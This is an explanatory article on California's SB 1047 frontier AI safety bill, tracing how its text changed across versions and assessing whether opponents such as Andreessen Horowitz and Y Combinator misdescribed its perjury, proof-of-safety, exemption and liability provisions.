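# The claim that opponents of California's SB 1047 misdescribed the bill

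## What SB 1047 required and how its text changed

Senate Bill 1047 was a California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. It would have required companies that train such models to plan how to prevent catastrophes before training began and to test the finished model before releasing it. The state's Attorney General could have sued companies that failed to comply. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. A narrower law by Wiener, SB 53, followed in 2025.

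Much of the fight over the bill was about what it contained. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, went through successive versions and argued that many opponents were describing provisions that did not exist. Wiener made much the same complaint. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) campaigned against the bill, as did Y Combinator, which funds and trains early-stage startups. Dean Ball, a policy writer, published some of the earliest detailed criticism. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked for amendments in July and obtained several in August.

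In its analysis of the bill for a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed three sponsors (outside groups that backed the bill from the start): the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The committee also listed trade associations that opposed the bill, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet.

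### The harms in view

Wiener aimed the bill at a small class of disasters. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), in its analysis for a hearing on 2 April, described the purpose as making developers "put appropriate safeguards and policies into place to prevent critical harms". "Critical harm" was the term on which most of the duties turned. In the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), it covered:

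- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
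- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". It excluded some harms, most importantly those caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources. A biased hiring tool or an embarrassing deepfake fell well outside the harms the bill covered.

Until June, the bill relied on a different term, "hazardous capability". This meant a model's ability to help someone cause one of the listed disasters, if doing so without such a model would be "significantly more difficult". The Assembly committee thought this comparison left too much uncovered. For example, the bill might not cover a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, since the robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife. The committee dropped "hazardous capability" and based the duties on the risk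 of causing or enabling a critical harm.

### Which models, and whose

The bill applied to "covered models", and the main test was training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while a model learns from its data. In every version, the threshold was 10^26 of these operations, called FLOPs. The bill's definition of a computing cluster covered machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would reach the threshold in about eleven and a half days. The Assembly committee estimated in June 2024 that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the threshold amount.

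From 5 June, the bill covered a model only if the computing power also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as reasonably assessed by the developer and not counting salaries. Because a model had to meet both the compute and cost thresholds, a very large model could fall outside the bill if computing became cheaper. The committee anticipated this. Its amendments let regulators change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could change the dollar figure, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation.

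Fine-tuning means giving an already trained model further training on new data, which adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) and so changes what it does. It can take very little data. The committee cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that put the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). It compared these with OpenAI's advice that behaviour starts to shift after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million. Someone else could therefore be circulating an altered copy of a company's model a week after its release. The bill called a copy or modified version a "derivative model", and the original developer could remain responsible for it. Legislators changed how responsibility was divided between the original developer and whoever modified the model more than once, finally setting a threshold for fine-tuning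 in both compute and money.

The June amendments also narrowed the meaning of "developer". The February text defined a developer as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, with a list of exceptions. The committee worried that the exceptions were a loophole. The list exempted computing clusters, so the committee asked whether OpenAI could escape the bill by buying one. The amended text defined a developer as whoever did the initial training, or enough fine-tuning to create a new covered model.

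### What developers had to do

The duties in the final text are easiest to follow in the order a company would have met them.

Before training started, the developer had to have reasonable cybersecurity against theft and misuse of the model, including by "advanced persistent threats", the bill's term for skilled and well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services. It had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which critics called a kill switch. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out its protections, its testing procedure, the conditions under which it would shut the model down, and how it could change the protocol later. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer then had to name senior staff responsible for compliance, publish the protocol with any justified redactions, and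 give the Attorney General the full version on request.

Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer then had to test whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer had to keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced to that model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not legally release the model.

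Other duties lasted as long as the model stayed in use. The developer had to review its protocol every year and, from 1 January 2026, hire an independent auditor annually. A senior officer had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The developer had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them. An incident was anything that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting without a user's request. The bill also barred retaliation against employees who told the state about dangers.

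The Attorney General was responsible for enforcing the bill and could bring a civil suit. If a violation caused death, bodily harm or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those caps would be $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders.

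Two other provisions drew less attention. The bill required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. It also directed the state to plan a public cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups, if a later budget funded it.

### The versions

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047: the one Wiener introduced, ten amended prints, and the enrolled text that went to the governor. Most of the disputes concern five stages of the text. The first is the February version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which had a slightly different title. The second and third are the California Legislature's prints of 16 April and 5 June. The fourth consists of the amendments that the Assembly committee set out for 18 June,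 and the fifth is the enrolled text.

| Version | Models covered | Standard of safety | Certification | Enforcement and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February (introduced) | Over 10^26 FLOP in 2024, or similar expected performance | Developer must determine whether it can "reasonably exclude" hazardous capability; if not, its protocol must give reasonable assurance | Yearly, to the Frontier Model Division; perjury clause only for a finding that the model is safe before training | Attorney General must sue on reasonable cause; Division in the Department of Technology |
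| 16 April | Over 10^26 FLOP, or enough compute to match a 2024 model of that size | Same tests, but seeking the exemption is now optional | Yearly, to the Division, now under penalty of perjury | Attorney General may sue; same Division |
| 5 June | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Reasonable assurance, for exemption and protocol alike | As in April | As in April |
| June to July (amendments of 18 June) | As on 5 June, plus covered models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Reasonable assurance; no exemption | Yearly, to the Division, under penalty of perjury | Attorney General; Division now under a Board of Frontier Models |
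| Final (last amended 22 August) | As in June, but fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million | Reasonable care | Yearly statement to the Attorney General, no perjury clause | Attorney General; the board remains, the Division is gone |

The Frontier Model Division was a proposed state office that would have issued guidance and received developers' certificates. In every version of the bill, the power to sue belonged to the Attorney General. In the final text, the Government Operations Agency took over updating the compute thresholds, subject to the board's approval.

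"Reasonable assurance" was a legal standard for how sure a developer had to be. The 5 June version of the bill added that it did not mean full or practical certainty. "Reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence law, was a standard for how careful a developer had to be.

The exemption in the table had two names before it was removed from the bill. The February version required a developer to decide, before training, whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that the model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A developer that made this finding was exempt from most of the other duties for that model. One way to qualify was to show that the model would perform worse on all the relevant benchmarks than another model that was clearly harmless. The 8 April version still required developers to make this assessment, but on 16 April legislators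 changed "shall" to "may" and renamed the result a "limited duty exemption". A developer could now ignore the exemption and carry out the full set of duties, or train the model under those duties and claim the exemption after testing.

That arrangement lasted about two months. The exemption was still in the 5 June version of the bill, but the Assembly committee's amendments for 18 June removed it, and the next version is dated 20 June. The committee found it confusing to ask developers to assess a model before it existed, and quoted the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint that this was a "catch-22". It also saw little reason for a bill based on the idea that very large models are risky to exempt some of them entirely. The amended bill required every developer of a covered model to write a protocol and assess the risks.

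### The votes and why the dates matter

The Senate and Assembly first voted on quite different versions of the bill. When the Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, the text included the exemption but not the $100 million floor. The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 2 July, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) recorded, and on 19 July another firm, Orrick (2024), described the two-part test of compute and cost to its clients. Large amendments followed in August. According to Wikipedia's article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Assembly passed the final version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it by 30 to 9 the next day. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, objecting in part to the choice of which models to cover.

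SB 1047 had twelve versions, so a statement about the bill should be compared with the wording available on the day it was made. A critic writing in May could not have known of the $100 million floor, while one who attacked the exemption in August was criticizing a provision that legislators had removed two months before. Likewise, the bill's defenders cannot answer a complaint from the spring by quoting the reasonable-care standard of August. Even an exact date doesn't always show which text someone was using, because amendments sometimes became public before the amended bill did. The committee's analysis for 18 June set out the new wording in full while the official print was still that of 5 June, so someone writing that week could have been working from either.

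## The charge of misinformation and the opponents' defence

The harshest version of the charge was that powerful investors and companies lied about SB 1047 and got others to repeat the lies. In *Guide to SB 1047*, published on 20 August 2024, Mowshowitz accused a16z and Meta of leading a "well-funded, deliberate, intense and deeply dishonest campaign". He said they knowingly spread false information and coordinated to make the opposition look much bigger than it was.

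Over the year he accused some critics of not reading the bill and others of misreading it. He said others did not understand how courts apply a law, and so mistook ordinary legal words like "reasonable" for traps. He accused a fourth group of saying things they knew were false, and only this last accusation was one of disinformation. A reader can identify a misreading by comparing the claim with the text, but proving a lie also requires evidence of what the speaker knew.

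Mowshowitz sympathized with people who were confused about the bill. He had spent many hours on it, and many of the people arguing about it had never looked at legislation this closely before. Someone told him about an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people felt confident that the state could not lower the $100 million threshold. Lowering it would have required a new law, so the result suggests that many people were confused.

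### How the accusation hardened

In February 2024, the complaint was that opponents exaggerated. Ball had written that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". Mowshowitz, in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, replied that critics respond this way to every AI proposal, whatever it contains, and headed his last section "Crying Wolf". He acknowledged that he might have misunderstood the bill himself. He also criticized the bill, mostly for being too weak, because developers could game the benchmarks used to show that a model was safe and the fines were too small. He called the public computing cluster a terrible idea.

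Many objections followed in the spring. Mowshowitz's question-and-answer piece from May, *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, sorted them into useful criticism, misreadings and alarmist rhetoric. His clearest example of the rhetoric came from the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, which had told its readers that the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers". In fact, the division would have had no power to arrest anyone or block a model's release.

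The same piece conceded two real flaws:

- The definition of a derivative model was too broad. Someone could take a weak model, train it much further, and leave the original developer responsible for the result. Mowshowitz proposed that responsibility should pass to the new developer once the further training used 25 percent of the original compute or 10^26 FLOPs, whichever was lower.
- The test for hazardous capability compared a person using the model with a person who had no covered model at all. As such models spread, almost any complex task would become easier with one, including harmful tasks. He wanted the comparison to be with someone who could use covered models already known to be safe.

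The June amendments addressed both points, though legislators may not have read him. The amendments removed the comparison and set a new fine-tuning threshold close to the 2.5 × 10^25 FLOPs that his formula gives for a model trained with exactly 10^26 FLOPs.

In May Mowshowitz still asked for room for "good faith disagreements", but by July he had mostly stopped doing so. In *AI #71* he wrote of continued "bad faith attacks" and said that people who kept repeating the same false claims no longer even disappointed him. As one example, he cited an attack by Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, on Dan Hendrycks, who had advised on the bill. LeCun had accused Hendrycks of posing as an academic, although other AI researchers cite Hendrycks's work heavily. In the August guide he accused a16z and Meta of knowingly making false claims, and later that month he described a disinformation campaign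 against the bill.

### Wiener's letter and two outside judgements

Wiener, the bill's author, was more careful. *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), dated 1 July, called both organisations respected and talented, and asked them for detailed proposals, which he said neither had sent. He rejected as false the claims that developers would go to prison for failing to foresee misuse, that the bill would effectively ban open-source releases, and that companies could escape it by leaving California. He said he understood the worry that a fixed compute threshold would age badly, and he offered to rewrite unclear language. He clearly attributed a motive to his opponents only once, when he called the prison claim a "scare tactic" designed to frighten founders.

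The letter also contains a mistake. Wiener wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs", but the bill did not yet contain that second condition. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) attributes the limit on suits before any harm to the final amendments; until then, the Attorney General could have sued over negligent safety practices alone.

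The Brookings commentary, published on 27 September, two days before the veto, largely supports Wiener. It says opponents significantly misrepresented four things: how certain of safety a developer had to be, what counts as perjury, how far the shutdown duty reached, and which developers the bill covered. However, it calls one prominent version of the shutdown claim "more ambiguous" because the June text was unclear. It acknowledges that some of the dispute came from different philosophies of regulation and some from real defects in the bill, and it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. It also wrongly states that the bill originally defined covered models by computing power only, when the February text also covered models of similar expected performance.

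*Lies and deception*, an article in the AI publication Transformer co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, went much further and accused a16z of "outright lies". It concentrates on two claims, that developers had to prove their models could never cause harm and that the shutdown provision would kill open-source AI. It names Ball and the journalist Timothy Lee as critics who argued in good faith. Transformer was not neutral, though. It headlined its response to the veto *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, a 2024 article in *The Nation*, also accuses a16z of having "brazenly lied", but it adds little as a second opinion because Lovely wrote it too.

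### Reading a bill as it could be enforced

Mowshowitz had accused Ball of reading the bill unrealistically, as if officials would enforce every word to the letter. If laws worked like that, Mowshowitz wrote, everyone would be in jail within the week. Ball answered within days of the February post, and his reply is still the best defence of the critics' method.

*A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, published in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains why he read the bill literally anyway. Ball argued that a new law on a new subject has almost no court decisions behind it, so the text is all anyone has to go on. Regulators do sometimes enforce the letter of the law, as in his example of nuclear power. They also stretch old statutes to gain power, under presidents of both parties. Courts may eventually narrow a badly written clause, but a lawsuit is expensive and takes years, and a young company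 can go bankrupt before it wins. If officials instead choose when to enforce the law, enforcement depends on who they are, and politics will influence them.

I think of this as an argument about who pays for uncertainty, and on that Ball has a point that Mowshowitz never quite answered.

 

Ball did not apply the literal method consistently. He too relied on a prediction about judges when he left the bill's very broad definition of artificial intelligence out of his criticism, because he expected courts to narrow it. The method also supports some claims better than others. It justifies criticising a clause that gives an official a power, even if no official is likely to use it. But "the bill will outlaw open source" is a prediction, and needs an argument about what officials and companies would do. Ball partly withdrew that claim, saying he should have written "new open-source foundation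 models", meaning the large general-purpose models that others build on.

Ball was right on one point about the bill's text. Mowshowitz had denied that the bill imposed precautions before training, but Ball quoted the clause that imposed them on any developer who could not show in advance that a model was safe. Mowshowitz had listed the required precautions correctly earlier in the same post, so evidently a careful reader with no wish to deceive could still misdescribe the bill.

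### Andreessen Horowitz's reply

Andreessen Horowitz answered Wiener on 2 August in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, objected to being characterised as a fearmonger and said that several of Wiener's own claims were "inconsistent with a plain reading" of the bill.

Ramaswamy's best example was the shutdown duty. Wiener had written that it applied only to models in the developer's control. Ramaswamy pointed out that the bill's wording at the time attached that condition to derivative models and not to covered models. Brookings later acknowledged this ambiguity, and the final amendments removed it. Wiener had also claimed that the bill was limited to developers doing business in California, but Ramaswamy noted that nothing in the text imposed that limit. He agreed that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but argued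 that officers would still be swearing to guesses about risk.

Much of the rest was about vagueness. The bill's only explanation of "reasonable assurance" was that it did not mean certainty. Ramaswamy wrote that courts might settle the meaning in time, but that until then developers would hold back. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a similar complaint about unclear requirements. Neither argument depends on a false description of the bill, since a reader can quote a clause accurately without knowing what it requires.

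Other opponents rejected the bill's purpose, and telling them to read it would not have changed their minds. The blog From the New World dismissed fears of human extinction as "baseless" and still opposed the bill after the August amendments. Ball wrote that his quarrel with Mowshowitz over the bill came from their profound disagreement about existential risk. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI startup, told a Fortune reporter that he had read every version of the bill and that its essence had not changed (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). He wanted laws on particular uses of AI, such as voice-cloning scams.

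### Error or deceit

Lovely and Transformer come closest to making a case that opponents lied. They contrast a16z's claim that developers must "prove" their models could not cause harm with a sentence already in the bill that said certainty was not required. a16z knew of that sentence by 2 August, because Ramaswamy had quoted it in a letter. Anyone at the firm who repeated the claim after that date would have had little excuse. The letter does not show what his colleagues knew when they first made the claim.

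Lovely and Transformer also point to a16z's record. In November 2023, the firm told President Biden that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of knowing why an AI model does what it does, had been "resolved". Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, later retracted the claim but left it pinned to his Twitter page. This suggests the firm was at least careless about correcting itself. Neither a16z nor Casado responded to the article's request for comment, and the article cites no internal message or insider to show that anyone knew the claims about SB 1047 were false.

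The firm had a financial motive, though investors can also sincerely hold views that serve their interests. In December, after the veto, Casado acknowledged the problem, saying, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," according to Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*. He thought he should have a voice in the conversation but should not have been driving it. He did not withdraw his objection that the bill made developers liable in a way that broke with decades of software policy.

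Mowshowitz himself gave a reason to doubt that opponents were lying. He believed that they had misunderstood the bill so badly that they killed the limited duty exemption, which could only have helped them, presumably without realising what they were doing. A campaign can include both liars and confused people, but that episode fits confusion better. Wiener also made a mistake, about lawsuits, and nobody concluded that he was lying. His opponents deserve the same allowance for a first error, but less of it if they repeat the error after being corrected.

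### What the campaign changed

In August, Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and that the bill had drawn so much opposition because it was "insufficiently clean". Mowshowitz instead blamed the opposition on a disinformation campaign by a16z and others, most of whom he thought would have opposed any bill.

The amendments give some support to both the charge and the defence. Brookings judged that false claims that the bill required certainty probably helped to get "reasonable assurance" removed. But it called the limit on lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred the most significant amendment. That amendment came from Anthropic, which had understood the earlier text and wanted it changed.

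Public opinion barely moved. The AI Policy Institute, a polling group, had found Californians in favour of the bill by 59 percent to 20, and its new poll, with wording that Ball helped to write, found them in favour by 62 to 25. Few voters had thought much about the bill, however, and in late summer Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #78* that the debates mattered only as far as they influenced Newsom.

Newsom's veto message, which Mowshowitz reproduced in full in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, repeated none of the best-known false claims about the bill. It did not mention prison, kill switches or startups leaving the state. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and that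 it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Mowshowitz did not believe the argument about small models. Weeks earlier Newsom had publicly worried about a "chilling effect", and a bill that covered more companies would have done little to ease that worry. Mowshowitz suggested that the real reason was concern for the industry, successful lobbying, or presidential ambition. If he was right, the veto message is poor evidence of why Newsom vetoed the bill, but it doesn't follow that misinformation was the reason. The blog Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, called a16z's campaign dishonest but said other opponents might have had more political influence. It pointed to Ron Conway, an investor and major Newsom donor who had helped him survive a recall election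 in 2021.

False claims could still have reached the governor indirectly, and Lovely and Transformer traced one possible route. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher whose startup a16z had funded, wrote that the bill's kill switch would devastate open source. Nancy Pelosi cited Li when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi. On the day of the veto, Newsom named Li among the people who would help design California's next rules. This shows how a disputed claim gained respected backers, but not whether it changed Newsom's decision.

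### The test of SB 53

Hendrycks, like Mowshowitz, had predicted that venture capitalists would oppose the bill "irrespective of its content", as Goldman reported. Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, was a partial test of that prediction. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers, but it had no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

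Several critics of the earlier bill responded more favourably to the new law. Ball credited its drafters with technical realism and restraint. Meta, which Mowshowitz had named alongside a16z, called the law a positive step. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed and blamed the earlier bill's problems on prescriptive technical mandates, much as it had in 2024.

The prediction was more accurate for other opponents. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that had fought SB 1047, also opposed SB 53. Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, praised some of SB 53's provisions for startups but still objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI. He could make that policy objection without misdescribing the bill. SB 53 also required much less of developers than SB 1047 had, so the critics who accepted it might still have fought a cleaner version of SB 1047.

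## Disputed claims about prison, proof of safety and liability

### Prison for failing to foresee misuse

In a June 2024 open letter, Y Combinator wrote that the bill's perjury clause meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". About 140 AI startups also signed the letter, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024).

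The clause concerned a certificate of compliance, which a developer had to send to the Frontier Model Division within 30 days of first releasing a covered model and again every year while the model stayed in use. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, signed the yearly certificate under penalty of perjury. In the California Legislature's print of 3 July, the certificate had to set out the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause, the risk that the safety and security protocol would fail to prevent them, and how the officer had checked that the company was complying.

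Y Combinator's claim was false, because failing to foresee a misuse of a model is not perjury. Brookings explained that in California a person commits perjury only by willfully stating that something is true while knowing it is false. If a terrorist later used the model in a way nobody at the company had thought of, the certificate might turn out to be wrong, but the officer who signed it would not have known that. Wiener said on 1 July that honest mistakes and incorrect predictions are not perjury, and that people already sign tax returns and driver's licence applications on the same terms.

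Andreessen Horowitz had said more broadly that the bill would "impose civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers". Wiener called this misleading. It was literally true, since he agreed that people who intentionally lied to the government would face criminal liability, but the firm had left out this condition.

In his reply of 2 August for Andreessen Horowitz, Ramaswamy conceded that perjury requires willfulness, which he defined as willingness to commit the act with knowledge of the facts. He then made a better argument than Y Combinator's, which was that officers would have to swear to judgements, such as how bad a harm might be and how likely the safeguards were to fail, as well as to simple facts like the date of a test. An officer who left out a remote but terrible possibility might worry that a prosecutor would later call the omission a lie. Lawyers would therefore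 advise companies to list every danger they could think of, and the state would learn very little from the certificates. Ramaswamy cited research on financial reporting which found that analysts make worse decisions when disclosure exceeds a certain volume.

This argument is about what honest people would do out of fear, so a correct account of perjury does not refute it. Its strength depends on how likely a prosecution seemed. Brookings noted that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and convict even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove, though some critics feared an ambitious prosecutor. The certificate also covered only harms that the model might "reasonably" cause, so an officer had a good defense for leaving out a far-fetched one. Ramaswamy also got the timing wrong when he suggested that developers would have to swear to a product's risks before it reached the market. The first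 certificate was not due until 30 days after release. Only the limited duty exemption had involved a sworn statement before training, and legislators had removed it in June.

On 6 August, the venture capital industry's trade association, NVCA (2024), warned more mildly of "potential imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities". That would have been accurate if it had said "knowingly misrepresenting". But the association listed prison among the penalties for failing to make a certification, and a company that files nothing has not lied under oath. DeepLearning.AI, which Andrew Ng founded, complained that the requirements were unclear, which is closer to Ramaswamy's argument than to Y Combinator's.

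Wiener dropped the perjury clause in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary of his changes, says that the amended bill "imposes no new criminal liability". Certificates became "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the Attorney General. The July certificate had to specify the nature and magnitude of possible critical harms, but legislators changed this to "an assessment" of them, which an officer could more easily sign honestly. California's ordinary civil liability for lying in official documents still applied. Brookings doubted that removing the perjury clause would make much practical difference, because perjury convictions are rare.

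### Proving that a model is safe

Critics often said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of their model could cause a catastrophe. Brookings reported that opponents at Caltech called that degree of confidence "virtually impossible". NVCA wrote in its August letter that developers would have to certify that a model was "entirely free of potential hazards", even if someone removed its protections.

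How wrong the claim about proof of safety was depends on when it was made. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's description of an early version, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. A reader could fairly take that as requiring something close to proof, although "reasonably" softened it. Developers who did not seek the exemption still had to name, in their protocols, test results that would meet the same standard.

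On 5 June legislators replaced the phrase with "reasonable assurance", which that day's print of the bill defined as not meaning "full certainty or practical certainty". After the committee amendments later that month, a protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. That wording allowed some risk, and some doubt about how large the risk was. Claims that the bill required proof of safety were already exaggerated in the spring, and from 5 June the bill's definition contradicted them. The Caltech letter came after that definition was added.

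NVCA sent its letter two months after the June text appeared, yet it still quoted the "reasonably exclude" standard as current. It also used the bill's February title and placed the Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology. It described fines based on development costs, but the June text based them on the cost of computing power. The association was probably working from a spring version of the bill. It was right, however, that developers had to consider people removing safeguards. The bill counted this as a post-training modification, and a developer's protocol had to explain how its tests dealt with such modifications.

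A more serious objection was that no developer could honestly give even reasonable assurance. Brookings accepted that finding out everything a frontier model can do is difficult, and that companies are still working out how to test for it. Andreessen Horowitz complained that no standard safety benchmarks existed.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which supported the bill and strengthened it in June, doubted that developers could meet one of its requirements. A developer remained responsible for copies of its model that other people had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, 30 percent of the main compute threshold. The committee used the critics' word when it described this as "guaranteeing the safety" of the model across that whole range, and it added, "It is not clear that this is possible." It responded by letting the Frontier Model Division adjust the fine-tuning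 threshold from 2027, but this would not have helped anyone who had to write a protocol before then.

In August, legislators replaced the bill's "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care." If a company ran every test known at the time, found nothing dangerous, and admitted that the tests might have missed something, a court applying the new standard would ask whether a sensible developer would have tested that way, rather than whether the results justified confidence in the model.

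The California Legislature's final text gave courts four things to consider, none of them decisive:

- the quality of the developer's protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

The 5 June version of the bill had a similar list, but only as material for jury instructions that the Frontier Model Division would draft. Brookings expected the new reasonable care standard to be somewhat less strict for developers and more predictable, since courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years.

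The bill banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, however careful the developer had been, but legislators narrowed the ban. The July version applied if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm, while the final version required an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" one.

### An exemption that nobody had to claim

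The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described a "catch-22" in which a developer could not know whether a model qualified for the limited duty exemption without training it, but "cannot train a model until such a determination is made". If this were true, the bill would have stopped companies from training frontier models at all.

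The Chamber had misread the bill. The exemption had been optional since April, and the California Legislature's print of 5 June still let a developer train a model under the full duties and claim the exemption after testing. Even in February, when the assessment was compulsory, a developer whose model did not qualify could still train it under the full duties. The committee repeated part of the mistake when it criticised the bill for asking developers to assess a model that did not yet exist, without mentioning that they could also qualify after training.

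A different clause in the 5 June print could have stopped a training run. It barred developers without an exemption from starting to train a model if there was an unreasonable risk that someone could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The committee deleted that clause in the same amendments that removed the exemption.

Mowshowitz was nearly right that the exemption could only have helped developers. A company that claimed it by honest mistake would have stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and did not operate the model until it met the other requirements. The main burden was a sworn certificate explaining why the model qualified, which a company could have avoided by not claiming the exemption.

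The exemption also narrowed the definition of hazardous capability. Under the 5 June text, a capability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model that did not qualify for the exemption. If an exempt model would have helped a criminal just as much, the developer of a more powerful model had a defence.

Few companies would have qualified before training, though, because few would spend over $100 million on computing power for a model they expected to do worse on the benchmarks than an existing harmless or exempt one. The option of qualifying after testing was probably more useful.

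It is less clear that the critics caused the exemption's removal. The committee quoted the Chamber at length, so the misreading evidently had some influence. But the committee also objected to exempting any very large model, which was reason enough to remove the exemption even if nobody had misread it.

### "Police powers"

Brookings quoted a longer version of Alliance for the Future's claim about the Frontier Model Division, without naming the speaker. In this version, the Division's "police powers" would let it jail developers for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". The reference to jail rules out the innocent reading of "police power" as American lawyers' term for a state's general authority to protect health and safety.

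The claim was false, because the Division would have been an office for reviewing documents and giving advice. Under the California Legislature's 5 June print of the bill, it would have read developers' certificates, published summaries of them, advised the Attorney General about possible violations, issued guidance, published anonymised incident reports and charged fees. It would also have advised on what the governor might do in an AI emergency, but the bill gave the governor no new powers. The Division could not sue or arrest anyone, so ordinary prosecutors would have had to bring any perjury case.

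A better complaint from critics would have been that the Division could in effect write rules. Until the June committee amendments, any developer without an exemption had to "implement all covered guidance", which included the Division's own guidance. The Division could also set extra criteria for safety protocols.

The amendments required developers only to "consider" the guidance, but they gave the Division new power to change the compute thresholds starting in 2027. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill put "no requirements or guardrails" on this process. That was an exaggeration too, because the committee's text required the Division to follow technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards. In August legislators removed the Division from the bill.

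### New civil liability

Wiener's own account of the bill was least accurate on civil liability. In his July letter, he pointed out that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer under tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs. He called the liability in SB 1047 "profoundly smaller and more narrow". He also mistakenly wrote that the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe.

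The bill's enforcement clause at the time would have let the Attorney General sue anyone found to be violating any part of the law, and a court could have fined a developer even if nobody had been hurt. Orders to stop a violation or delete a model would have required some harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but a single injury or some property damage would have been enough.

Two days after Wiener's letter, the California Legislature published a rewritten enforcement section. It still allowed fines when no harm had occurred, and it let the state's Labor Commissioner sue over the mistreatment of whistleblowers. Wiener's statement was therefore wrong about both the text when he wrote it and the rewritten version.

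Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill plainly expanded developers' liability. Ramaswamy argued that contracts already limited what software companies owed their users, and quoted a California decision that contracts can bar negligence claims for purely financial losses. This argument is weaker than it seems, because people killed or injured in an attack have suffered more than a financial loss, and most would have no contract with the developer. His stronger evidence was the bill's long list of new duties and the Attorney General's power to seek fines, shutdowns and deletion.

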